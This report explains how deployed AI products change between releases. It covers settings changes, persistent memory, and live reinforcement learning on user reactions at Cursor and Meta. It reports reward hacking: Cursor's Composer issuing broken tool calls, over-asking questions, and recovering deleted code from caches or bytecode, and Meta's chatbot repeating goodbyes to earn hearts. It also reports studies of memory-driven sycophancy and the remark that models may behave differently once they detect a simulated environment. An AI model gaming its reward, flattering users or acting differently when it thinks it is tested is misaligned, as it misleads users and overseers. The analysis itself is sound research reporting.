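Developers who build on OpenAI's models can often postpone a change. When OpenAI switched the general name of one of its voice models to a newer snapshot in January 2026, it told developers how to keep using the old one. ChatGPT users have less control. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, four months after releasing it. It automatically moved existing conversations to newer models, so later replies in a conversation could come from different weights than earlier ones.

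### Changes without new weights

OpenAI says every major GPT-4o update involved new post-training, and therefore new weights, but many other changes that users notice involve neither. On 22 January 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by editing its system prompt, and the developer changelog has no new snapshot for that day. On 10 February it gave the same model a more measured tone, and a new snapshot did appear in the changelog. Users would have had trouble telling which kind of change they were seeing.

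Changing a model's settings can also change its behaviour. Reasoning models work through a problem before they answer, and OpenAI controls how long they spend on it. On 10 January 2026, it lowered two of the time settings for GPT-5.2 Thinking because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. By mistake, it also lowered the "Extended" setting, which people choose when they want more thought. OpenAI corrected this on 4 February, so the error lasted 25 days, much longer than the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. In its account of its launch checks, OpenAI discusses new models but doesn't say whether a change of settings has to pass the same checks.

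The thinking-time change also shows that user behaviour can affect the product without any training, because staff saw what people preferred and changed a numerical setting.

Routing, which determines which model answers a message, is another such layer. In 2025 ChatGPT sent messages that showed acute distress to a reasoning model. That October OpenAI trained GPT-5 Instant to handle them equally well and began sending them to that model instead, so one announcement covered both new weights and a new route. In September 2026 OpenAI stopped automatically switching Plus and Pro users from Instant to a reasoning model, except for safety purposes. The same question could then get a faster answer based on less reasoning, even though neither model had changed.

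Product names are also a poor guide to weights. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's four "Healthcare" models of November 2026 are existing models with extra software for clinical questions. Companies can also withdraw a model temporarily. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 on 12 June, three days after launching it, and restored access on 1 July.

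Even a simple software fix can change results. In September 2026, OpenAI fixed a bug in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna processed images and advised developers to rerun their own tests. In February of that year, it had made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster for developers and said the weights were unchanged. OpenAI gives less detail about most updates.

### From a conversation to the weights

ChatGPT has a "model-improvement" setting for each account that controls whether OpenAI may use that person's chats to improve its models. Locking a chat hides it from the ordinary history but doesn't change the setting. The setting applies to a temporary chat once the user saves it. OpenAI doesn't train on passwords that people type into websites through ChatGPT's browser. OpenAI mentions the setting in passing when it describes other features, and doesn't say there what the default is or how it uses the chats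 that the setting allows.

Permission to train on a chat also doesn't show that the chat changed a model. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026, it said that the model "directly reflects user feedback" on tone, relevance and the flow of conversation. That could mean that OpenAI used a reward signal made from millions of ratings, or that staff read complaints and wrote better examples. Anthropic's launch notes from February to September 2026, and Google's from February to July, describe what each model does better but don't mention whether users' conversations contributed.

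OpenAI hasn't said how long it takes for a user's rating to change the weights, or when it collected the thumbs ratings used in the April 2025 update. The delay for general training data is better known. According to *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, a 2026 post on OpenAI's community forum, that model's knowledge stops at 30 April 2026, four months before its release. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o's knowledge in January 2025, the new cutoff was June 2024, about seven months earlier. These dates don't establish the delay for ratings, because reinforcement learning comes after pre-training and can use newer data.

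The release dates do give a minimum delay. A rating given on the day a new version appears can't affect ChatGPT's everyday model until at least the next version, which in 2026 came between 13 and 62 days later. A rating given just before a release almost certainly comes too late to affect it, since the new model has already been trained and tested by then. OpenAI doesn't disclose how long those steps take or how old a rating can be when it is used. If Willison read the April 2025 episode correctly, some ratings were about two years old when they were used.

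## Does persistent memory let an assistant learn as a recommender does?

An assistant can adapt to a user between releases through persistent memory, which is stored text or data about the user that the assistant reads in later conversations. If someone mentions in March that they are vegetarian and asks for recipes in April, the assistant can suggest meatless ones even though the model's weights haven't changed. A recommender that reads a user's latest clicks adapts in much the same way.

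### From saved notes to dreaming

According to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), the company began testing memory on a small share of users in February 2024. It launched the feature that April. In the first version, ChatGPT wrote short notes, called saved memories, during a conversation, relying on strong cues such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". It could carry only these notes into later conversations. The notes went out of date and sometimes conflicted. Thurrott's *OpenAI Is Improving How ChatGPT's Memory Works* quotes OpenAI's example of a user with one note about training for a marathon and another about a sprained ankle.

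In April 2025, ChatGPT also began to draw on users' past conversations, using a method OpenAI calls dreaming. A background process reads many of a user's chats and writes a description of the user, without being asked to remember anything. That June, free users got a lighter version that gave only short-term continuity between conversations.

OpenAI announced a rebuilt system on 4 June 2026. Until then, dreaming had supplemented the saved notes because it wasn't good enough to work alone. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the new system needs about a fifth of the computing power to serve free users, which made it practical to offer them dreaming at the quality the company wanted. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reports that ChatGPT now keeps a prose profile with categories such as work, hobbies and travel. Users can read a summary, correct it, add to it and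 tell ChatGPT which topics to bring up. Where the option is available, they can also go back to the old list of notes.

Claude and Gemini carry memories between conversations too. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design of such products, based partly on system prompts that outsiders had extracted by 2025. The product stores memories as text and adds them to the model's instructions at the start of each conversation. ChatGPT could extract new memories after each message, while Claude did so at the end of a session.

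### From a stated preference to a reply

OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a help page, gives enough detail to follow the vegetarian's preference through the current system.

1. **Storage.** The user mentions the diet while asking for dinner ideas, and the sentence stays in the chat history.
2. **Synthesis.** The background process reads that chat along with others and adds the diet to its description of the user. It can revise the description later. In OpenAI's example, a memory that someone is going to Singapore in July becomes a memory that they went.
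3. **Retrieval.** Weeks later, the user asks for a meal plan. ChatGPT looks for stored information that is likely to improve the reply, which it doesn't do for every message. It may also add the diet to a web search.
4. **Reply.** The model reads the retrieved text together with the question and suggests meals without meat. A list of sources under the reply may show which chat or note it drew on.

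Pulipaka and colleagues write the simplest form of this as an equation:

reply ~ f_θ(memories, question)

Here f is the model, θ is its weights, and the symbol ~ means that the model draws its reply from the probabilities it has calculated. Learning about the diet changes the memories and leaves θ as it was. A recommender's prediction has the same form:

score = f_θ(recent actions, candidate item)

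The current conversation in ChatGPT is roughly equivalent to the recent actions in Pinterest's model, and ChatGPT's stored profile is roughly equivalent to the model's summary of longer-term tastes. Both systems can respond to new information about a person without new weights.

The two models differ in how long they can use that input effectively without retraining. Pinterest had to keep retraining its model because the link between users' recent and later actions changed. The meaning of "vegetarian" is stable, however, so a memory can stay useful for months to an assistant with fixed weights, as long as it is still true.

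Persistent memory doesn't let an assistant use what it learns from one person to help another. If ChatGPT saves a note that a vegetarian hates its lentil recipes, the note improves its suggestions only for that person. Retraining a recommender does help other people. If people who save sofas on Pinterest start saving a particular lamp, retraining lets Pinterest suggest the lamp to the next person who saves a sofa.

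### Memory and click histories

A recommender stores what it infers from a person's click history as numbers that no user could read. YouTube users, for example, can delete a video from their watch history but can't see what the model inferred from it. ChatGPT's memory puts inferences into words, such as a preference for quiet dinners over crowded bars, which makes mistakes easier to find and fix. A user who finds a wrong inference in the memory summary can type a correction.

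OpenAI warns that the summary may leave out some of what ChatGPT remembers, and that the list of sources under a reply may not include everything that shaped the reply. Choosing "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring a fact up but doesn't delete it. To remove a fact completely, a user has to delete it wherever it appears in the summary, saved notes, old chats, uploaded files and connected apps such as email. Deleting a chat does not delete a note that ChatGPT made from it.

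LinkedIn judged its feed model by time spent and engagement, but OpenAI reports testing memory against three other aims: carrying useful facts forward, following preferences, and staying current as time passes. According to The Decoder, success at recalling facts rose from 41.5% with the 2024 system to 67.9% in 2025 and 82.8% in 2026. It also reports that the score for following preferences rose from 31.4% to 71.3%, and the score for staying current rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1%.

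These are better targets than time spent, but they cover only part of what can go wrong. OpenAI's announcement describes no test for whether ChatGPT uses a memory where it doesn't belong, or whether memory makes it agree with a user's mistaken belief. A reply that agrees with such a belief could do well on a test of following preferences. OpenAI doesn't say whether it measured how memory affects how long people spend with ChatGPT.

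### How OpenAI trains the memory writer

Some model has to read the chats and select what to save. If OpenAI trained that model on users' reactions, memory would have a second, slower feedback loop. The model would learn which kinds of notes lead to replies that people like. Flattering notes might do well, as flattering replies did in the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

The data for such training exists. OpenAI may use chats and "remembered information" from personal accounts to improve its models, unless the user switches off the model-improvement setting. By default, it doesn't train on content from business, enterprise or education accounts. Users can also mark the source behind a personalized reply as relevant or not relevant, and these ratings would make a convenient reward signal.

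OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether it does this. In describing its recall test, the company writes that the model is "rewarded" for using the right context. That is a reinforcement learning term, but the reward would come from answering a test question correctly, not from a user's approval. OpenAI also doesn't say which model writes the memories, what that model was trained to do, how often dreaming runs, or what happens to the relevance marks.

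### How a stored belief shapes later replies

A stored belief can influence later replies without any training, because the assistant reads it as input. Suppose a user insists that throwing belongings away is never right and asks for help with a method of keeping everything, called Sentimental Archiving. The assistant goes along with this and records the method as a preference in the user's profile. In a new chat, the user asks for a decluttering guide for a client and doesn't mention the method. The assistant writes a guide instructing the client to catalogue every item under Sentimental Archiving.

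This example comes from *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran 1,600 tasks with 16 models on two personal agents, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw, which write their own notes. In each task, a user made a doubtful claim over five messages. The researchers then wiped the conversation and asked three questions in a fresh chat, so only the agent's notes could carry over. A judge model scored each answer on criteria such as whether it sided with the claim and whether it treated the claim as fact.

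Later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it and 35.6% of runs where it had not. The second figure is well above zero because models sometimes agree with a claim they have never seen. Since the agents chose what to save, they may have saved claims they were already likely to accept. But the gap was still 28.4 points between runs of the same task, and 25.3 points when the model and agent were also the same.

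Writing a claim down often made it look more reliable. In 38.8% of runs, the note presented the claim with more authority than the user had given it, for example by turning a passing opinion into a settled fact about the user. In 25.0% of runs, the note left out that the claim came from the user. A model that reads such a note later cannot tell that the claim started as an opinion. Even when the follow-up questions came from a different domain, answers relied on the claim in 43.4% of runs if the agent had saved it, compared with 17.8% if it had not.

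Newer models fail less often. On Hermes-Agent, GPT-5.5 failed in 70.8% of runs and GPT-6 Sol in 15.2%. But saving a claim raised the failure rate from 16.8% to 40.8% across the four newest models from families in which an older generation was also tested.

Dreaming could add a feedback loop, since the background process reads chats in which ChatGPT's replies already reflect earlier memories. A belief the user stated once might then appear several times in the chat history, some of them in the assistant's words. Mao and colleagues tested only one round of saving and reuse, so their results don't show whether beliefs grow stronger over many rounds.

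### Why a short note can do more harm than a full conversation

Many developers add a separate memory system to their assistants instead of letting the model write its own notes. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested three such systems (Mem0, MemOS and Zep) with five models in *Recalling Too Well*. They simulated conversations in which a user held a misconception about science, medicine or morality, then asked the model a related multiple-choice question. The model received either the whole conversation or only the memories the system had extracted from it. They counted a reply as sycophantic if the model had answered correctly with no context but now chose the user's wrong answer.

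On moral questions, GPT-5.2 did this 5.7% of the time when it had the whole conversation. When memories replaced the conversation, the rate rose to 41.2% with Mem0, 34.3% with MemOS and 18.1% with Zep. These results are harder to interpret because the right answer is set by a consensus among crowd workers, and it may be reasonable for a model to use a user's moral views in its answer. The science and medicine questions have firmer answers, and on those the rate rose only from 1.1% to between 2.6% and 3.7%.

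The memories do more damage than the conversation itself, even though they contain less information. Bensal and colleagues trace much of the problem to extraction, which tends to keep the user's claims and drop the assistant's objections. When the simulated assistant argued against the misconception instead of supporting it, the sycophancy rate for Mem0 on moral questions fell only from 43.7% to 42.1%. The rate for Zep, which keeps more of what the assistant said, fell from 24.8% to 15.7%. When the user admitted the mistake, the rate for Mem0 fell to 6.9%.

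Memory also moved models towards correct answers when the user had been right. Models that had first got a moral question wrong switched to the correct answer in 72% to 87% of cases. So these systems make replies follow the user's opinion, whether it is right or wrong. Dreaming may do better because it works from whole chats and writes connected prose, but OpenAI doesn't say whether it records the assistant's objections.

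The way a product presents memories to the model can also affect sycophancy. Bensal and colleagues gave models the same full conversations under two different prompts. The sycophancy rate on moral questions was 12.6% with a minimal prompt and 21.4% with a prompt that introduced the conversation as memories about the user.

### When personalization turns into agreement

Researchers can't test ChatGPT's or Gemini's memory directly because the companies don't offer it through their APIs. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) created a substitute. They had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks, with an average of 90 messages each, and then used a model to condense each student's conversations into a memory profile.

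Next, they asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In all ten, forum users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't hint at this. The table gives the sycophancy rate without context, and the estimated change in percentage points when the model also had a student's conversations or memory profile.

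| Model | No context | With conversations | With memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

For three of the models, the condensed profile again had a larger effect than the conversations it came from. The profile came with an instruction to personalize the reply, which Jain and colleagues suspect mattered more than the information. Some of the effect may have nothing to do with the user, because adding unrelated conversations without personal details also raised the rate, by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 points for Gemini.

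The students also rated explanations of political topics from two of the models. Giving a model a student's conversations did not, on average, bring its explanations closer to the student's politics, but the explanations did move closer, by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale, when the model had inferred the student's views very accurately.

*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) found a more mixed pattern when models were not told to personalize. The study gave nine models short descriptions of invented users, with details such as age, job and personality. A judge model compared each reply with one written without the description, so 50% means no difference.

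On questions asking for personal advice, the judge found more emotional validation in the personalized reply in 65.8% of pairs and more hedging in 70.0%. But it found the personalized reply more accepting of the user's view of the problem in only 26.8% of pairs, so knowing about the user usually made the models challenge that view more. One reason may be that the model writing the other reply saw only the question, which contained nothing to suggest another view.

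Several of Kelley and Riedl's results were null. On the same kind of Reddit conflicts that Jain and colleagues used, personalization had no consistent effect on whether models accepted the user's framing (50.9%), and it didn't significantly change how any of the nine models assigned blame (50.3%). It also didn't systematically make models give in on factual questions. In debates, however, the personalized reply was more open to the user's position in 70.4% of pairs. Over ten rounds of argument, one of the models abandoned its position more often when the arguments drew on the user's supposed personal experience, but not when it was given a description of the user.

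The results on blame seem to conflict with those of Jain and colleagues. The two groups tested different models, and a profile condensed from two weeks of conversation is richer than an invented character. But the instruction to personalize plausibly explains much of the difference, which would fit the effect of prompts that Bensal and colleagues found. If so, a developer could reduce the problem by rewriting the instructions, without changing the memories or the weights.

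### Memories where they don't belong

Memories can also turn up in answers to questions that have nothing to do with the user. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) includes questions such as how HTTP differs from HTTPS, put to an assistant whose memories are about the user's love of cooking. Its 1,700 questions test for irrelevant personal references, repetition and sycophancy. The researchers tested six models with four ways of adding memory, and scores fell by 26.2% to 61.1% compared with the same models without memory.

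Some of that fall was inevitable, since a model with no memories can't use them in an answer. The sycophancy scores are more informative. When users made false statements about subjects connected to their lives, GPT-4o-mini scored 81.0 out of 100 for resisting them without memory, and between 37.8 and 44.4 with it. Hu and colleagues also found that models gave memory text more than twice as much attention as the question, after allowing for length. Attention measures how much the model draws on each part of its input, so this finding suggests, but doesn't prove, that the memories caused the errors.

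*PersistBench* reported the highest failure rates. Pulipaka and colleagues gave 18 models a set of memories and a question that deserved an objective answer. The user's beliefs distorted at least one of three replies on 97.8% of the items for the median model, and on 59% for the best, GPT-5.2. But the researchers had searched for combinations of memories and questions that made other models fail, so these rates are a poor guide to how often the problem occurs in ordinary use. The results are better evidence that memory can cause the problem, because failures dropped substantially when the researchers removed the memories.

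### Remedies

Since the weights don't change, developers can try to fix these problems by changing what the assistant stores, what it retrieves, or how it is told to use the retrieved memories. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), another test of memory and sycophancy, treats ignoring a memory, limiting its influence, updating it and using it as separate decisions that an assistant has to get right. The table shows how well some remedies worked and what drawbacks they had. Rates are comparable only within a study because different studies measure different things.

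| Remedy | Tested by | Sycophancy or failure rate | Effect on useful memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the model that memories may be wrong | Bensal and colleagues | 41.0% to 26.5% | recall fell from 73.6% to 72.6% |
| Extract from the assistant's messages too | Bensal and colleagues | 41.0% to 20.3% | recall rose to 75.2% |
| Store a summary instead of short notes | Bensal and colleagues | 41.0% to 12.8% | recall rose to 75.7% |
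| Retrieve only memories that closely match the question | Pulipaka and colleagues | 88% to 14% | failures to use helpful memories rose from 20% to 97% |
| Have a second model select the memories | Pulipaka and colleagues | almost unchanged | failures to use helpful memories rose from 19% to 27% |
| User takes the claim back in conversation | Mao and colleagues | 36.3% to 33.6% | not reported |
| User asks the agent to correct or delete the note | Mao and colleagues | 36.3% to 30.3% | not reported |
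| Tell the agent to treat every note as unverified | Mao and colleagues | 36.3% to 27.8% | not reported |

Strict retrieval works mainly by stopping the assistant from remembering, which defeats the purpose of having memory. Hu and colleagues found a milder form of this trade-off when they tested five ways of filtering or condensing memories before the model replied. The methods that reduced misuse most, by up to 20%, also tended to make the assistant worse, by up to 8.5%, at using memories when it should.

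Bensal and colleagues don't recommend simply switching to summaries, even though they look like the best option in the table, because their version had no way to reconcile a new summary with an old one. Contradictions would accumulate over months of use. Extracting from the assistant's messages often led the system to record the assistant's correction as the user's belief.

Mao and colleagues also tried prevention, by telling the agent firmly not to save such claims. With one model, MiniMax-M3, on Hermes-Agent, this cut the share of runs with a saved claim from 22.8% to 14.2%, and the failure rate from 35.3% to 29.3%. Fewer notes can't account for all of that improvement. The failure rate without a saved claim was 30.0%, which implies a rate of about 53% with one. Avoiding 8.6 saves in every 100 runs should therefore have lowered the overall rate by about

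0.086 × (53 − 30) ≈ 2 points,

and it fell by 6. The instruction probably also changed how the agent wrote the remaining notes, since fewer of them gave the claim extra authority.

An apology or retraction in conversation may not change the stored note, so it is safer for users to correct the note itself. In ChatGPT, they can do this by editing the summary it keeps, if the mistake appears there.

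### Memory on the four measures

Memory lets ChatGPT adapt to a user nearly as quickly as a recommender does, without waiting for a release. A saved note can affect the next conversation. Dreaming takes longer, though OpenAI doesn't disclose how much longer, and the company warns that changes and deletions can take time to spread through the system.

Nearly all of a memory update comes from live use, because a memory is made from what the user has said, uploaded or connected. Memory differs most from a recommender's training in scope, since each change affects only one person. OpenAI does this without training separate weights for each user. A false memory therefore does less damage than a flawed release, but it is also less likely to prompt complaints that lead staff to investigate.

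OpenAI tests the memory system as a whole but doesn't describe checking or approving individual memories before ChatGPT uses them. This leaves users to check the memories themselves, which they can do only afterwards and from an incomplete summary.

Persistent memory does not change an assistant's weights. It lets the assistant use one person's recent history, as a recommender does. A recommender also learns from everyone's behaviour, which changes its output even for new users. For an assistant to learn this way, a developer still has to train the model on live use.

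## Which AI products are already retrained on live use?

The clearest case is Cursor, which makes a code editor of the same name. It has retrained two models on users' reactions and deployed the new weights within hours. The first, Tab, suggests a programmer's next edit. The second, Composer, is an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code to carry out requests made in ordinary language.

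### Tab's reward for accepted suggestions

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit whenever they type a character or move the cursor, and the editor shows the prediction if the model's confidence is high enough. The programmer either accepts it by pressing the Tab key or ignores it. By September 2025, Tab was handling over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, published that month by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes how Cursor trains Tab on whether programmers accept or ignore its predictions.

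Cursor wanted to show fewer suggestions that programmers reject, because these break their concentration. In 2022, GitHub Copilot, a rival tool, used a separate filter that scored each suggestion using 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and hid any that scored below 15%. Cursor instead used reinforcement learning to train the Tab model itself not to make suggestions that users would probably reject.

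In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

which is positive only when p is above 25%. Training therefore pushes Tab to show suggestions with a better than one-in-four chance and to withhold the rest. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether it leads to further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

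The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Assuming the number of requests stayed the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so nearly all of the reduction came from suggestions they would have rejected. These figures don't show whether the accepted code was any better, and the simplified reward doesn't measure that either.

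Cursor's method relies on a result called the policy gradient theorem, which gives the direction in which to change the weights:

∇J(θ) = E[R(s, a) × ∇ log π_θ(a | s)]

J is the average reward, θ the weights, s the state of the user's code, a the model's action, and R the reward for that action. π_θ(a | s) is the probability that the model takes the action, and ∇ log π_θ(a | s) is the direction of change in the weights that makes the action more likely. A positive reward moves the weights in that direction, and a negative one moves them the opposite way.

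The E stands for an average over actions taken by the model with its current weights, so Cursor wants on-policy data, which comes from the version of the model being trained. After an update, all the reactions Cursor has collected are to the previous version, and it has to give the updated model to users to get new ones. In 2025, rolling out a Tab checkpoint and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

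### A new Composer checkpoint every five hours

In March 2026 Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described a similar process for Composer. One cycle has six steps:

1. Cursor serves a checkpoint to people who use Auto, a setting in which Cursor chooses the model.
2. The editor records how they respond, and Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from these interactions.
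3. Cursor's software turns the responses into rewards.
4. Training calculates how to adjust all the model's weights and applies the changes.
5. Cursor runs the new version through its test suites, which include its own benchmark of software tasks, to look for significant regressions.
6. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the new checkpoint and begins again.

The cycle takes about five hours, so Composer's weights can change several times a day.

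Cursor could already train Composer another way, by giving it tasks in simulated coding environments. A simulated computer can be very close to a real one, but the person who gives instructions and judges the results is much harder to imitate. Models can also sometimes tell that an environment is fake, and then behave differently than they do with users. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for Composer 2, gave this as a reason to keep training close to real use.

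Speed matters because of the on-policy requirement. As an invented example, suppose one version of Composer asks too few questions, so users react well whenever it asks one. An update that makes questions more common is an improvement. But if Cursor kept training on those old reactions, each update would make questions more common still, even after users had started to find them annoying. Jackson and colleagues cite this kind of overshoot as a reason to avoid stale data. They also say the reward is noisy even when the data is fresh, so each update needs a large batch of interactions.

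Live training has drawbacks that simulation avoids. Cassano called it "pretty inefficient" because many of the chips sit idle while Cursor waits for fresh data. In a simulation, the model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times, and the attempts can be compared during training. A live request gives only one attempt, and if it goes badly, a customer deals with the result.

The model also has to be good before live training starts, since people will abandon a bad one without giving feedback. Composer 2 began as Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor trained it further on code, then used large-scale reinforcement learning in simulated environments. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied much of the infrastructure, called live training "the cherry on top". Live use makes up a large share of each five-hour update but accounts for only a small part of what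 the model can do.

Cursor reported that in A/B testing with Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and latency (the wait for a response) fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't give the size of the test or the margins of error, or explain why latency fell. Part of Composer's reward comes from its edits, so the first result may partly measure what training aimed to raise. OpenAI's A/B test of the sycophantic GPT-4o had the same weakness.

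### Two flaws in Composer's reward

Composer's training also led to reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward score without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases.

The first involved tool calls, the structured commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor discarded any example with an invalid call, which seemed harmless because a malformed command reveals little about coding. But this meant that a broken call received no reward or penalty, while a proper attempt at a task Composer was likely to fail usually received a negative reward. Suppose that success earns 1 and failure −1, and that Composer succeeds one time in five. A proper attempt then earns −0.6 on average. Each penalty makes proper attempts less likely, and because the probabilities of all actions must add up to one, other actions become more likely. Broken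 calls were never penalised, so Composer began to produce them on hard tasks. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the data and penalising them.

In the second case, training taught Composer to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. A bad edit lowered its reward, but a question contained no code and so was not penalized. Cursor wanted some of this, because an agent should ask when a request is ambiguous. But a quirk in the reward meant that asking never became the worse option, however often Composer did it. Without a change, the share of responses with edits would have dropped steeply. Staff noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

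Tab's reward also has a safe option, since showing nothing always earns 0. It works in Tab because a suggestion has a higher expected reward than showing nothing once its chance of acceptance passes a threshold that Cursor chose. A suggestion with a 60% chance of acceptance earns 0.35 on average, so the model would earn less by withholding it. Composer's reward had no such threshold for asking questions.

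### Do real users expose reward hacking?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more chances to exploit flaws, because every step from data collection to the reward calculation may contain one. But they argue that the exploits are less likely to go unnoticed. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users want their work done and will react badly to a trick, so each attempt at reward hacking becomes in effect a bug report. They write that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it "by definition, leads to a better model".

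That last claim is true only because of its first clause. A reward that captured exactly what users want would leave nothing to hack, but Cursor's reward didn't capture that in either case. A user whose agent issued a broken command may well have been annoyed, but Cursor had discarded the example, so the annoyance couldn't affect training. Staff discovered that Composer was asking too many questions by monitoring how often it edited code.

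Monitoring can catch cheating in simulations as well. Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, trained on tasks that required it to rebuild a feature deleted from a program. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the model once recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and another time decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a missing interface. Cursor found both tricks with monitoring tools, and no users were involved.

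A weaker version of Cursor's argument is more convincing. Live use gives staff measures that a simulation may lack, such as how often people keep the agent's edits, and a sudden change in one of these measures is a good reason to investigate. But users take a long time to react to some bad results. Code with a hidden security flaw can stay in a program for months, and during that time it counts as an edit that people kept.

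### Meta's training on heart reactions

Meta has tested putting users' approval directly into the reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the hearts people can attach to replies from the Meta AI chatbot. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot in their second week. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart.

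The researchers first trained a reward model on a million past replies to predict the chance that a reply would get a heart. They then trained three versions of a larger chatbot model, using the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but giving the predicted hearts a different weight in each. Each version answered at least a million prompts in a live A/B test.

| Version | Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
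|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is from 1.00 to 1.28 hearts per thousand messages. The version that achieved it lost 16% on Han and colleagues' own helpfulness measure, and its safety scores fell somewhat, although their summary says helpfulness and safety were maintained. People rarely give a heart to a refusal, even a justified one, so the reward model tended to score refusals lower.

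The word "bye" became more common because people often give a heart to close a conversation. In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who had typed gibberish, or ended a conversation that had barely begun. Both of Meta's versions trained on hearts asked too few follow-up questions, about half as many as the baseline, whereas Composer's reward had made questions too common.

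The version with the most obvious reward hacking got the most hearts from users, so the hearts didn't reveal the problem. The researchers found it by reading that version's replies. The goodbyes probably accounted for few of the extra hearts. Even if "bye" doubles the chance of a heart, adding it to another 2.1% of replies raises the total by only about 2%. Most of the increase probably came from the more cheerful tone, which was the most visible change.

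Meta's reward model also predicted hearts well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts from real users. The problem was that giving a heart is different from having been helped. Cursor's argument depends on the two matching, which an accurate reward model can't ensure.

Han and colleagues preferred the moderate version. Meta's process was much closer to an ordinary release than to Cursor's cycle. Meta trained each version for one or two days on a fixed set of past reactions, then ran an A/B test.

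### Cursor since March 2026

Cursor was still retraining Composer on live use when Cassano gave his interview, a couple of weeks after the launch of Composer 2. He said the company was shipping a new version "every few hours" and trying to shorten the interval.

Cursor's later announcements describe other kinds of training. Cursor says that Composer 2.5 trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2 and learned from short hints inserted where it had made mistakes. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, from July 2026, describes a model that Cursor built with SpaceXAI, the SpaceX unit that develops Grok. The model's training included trillions of tokens of Cursor data, some of which recorded how developers work with agents. Live use therefore shaped Grok 4.5's weights too, but through a release, as at OpenAI.

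SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August 2026, according to The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* attributes the model's gains to a larger base model and a longer run of reinforcement learning. Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, reported that the Cursor editor became Grok Build at the end of November.

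None of these announcements mentions live retraining. This is only weak evidence that Cursor has stopped, because a launch announcement describes training before launch, and live retraining would begin afterwards. Composer 2.5 was still in service on 5 November, when outages.live's *Cursor* (2026) recorded a fault in it, but it is unknown whether its weights were still changing every few hours.

RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an open-source version of Tab's training, which uses a plugin that reports a rejection if the user hasn't accepted a suggestion within ten seconds. The developers didn't have enough users to train on, so another language model scored the suggestions from 0 to 10. A small coding model's average score rose from 4.5 to 6.9, slightly above that of a model about twenty times its size. This shows that the software works and that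 the model could learn what the scoring model rated highly, but it is weak evidence of how programmers would have reacted.

### xAI's weekly updates to Grok 4.20

Some accounts of Grok 4.20, which xAI released as a public beta in February 2026, describe a weekly version of Cursor's cycle. The website Aigazine describes four phases (deploy, collect, learn and validate) in which the model collects and adapts to user feedback, with A/B tests before each release. BASENOR's *Grok 4.20 Is Live* (2026), a post on a retailer's blog, reports that Elon Musk confirmed weekly upgrades in March and asked users for feedback.

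xAI does not appear to have said that it trained Grok 4.20's weights on user feedback. The weekly upgrades and requests for feedback could also come from a more ordinary process, in which staff read complaints and then edit the system prompt, fix the software or prepare a new checkpoint. The second beta, two weeks after the first, triggered image searches more accurately and displayed multiple images more reliably, which engineers could achieve with or without new weights. Businesses could also get the model as a conventional release, since Google Cloud's *Grok 4.20* lists a version dated 14 April 2026.

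### Why coding was a good place to start

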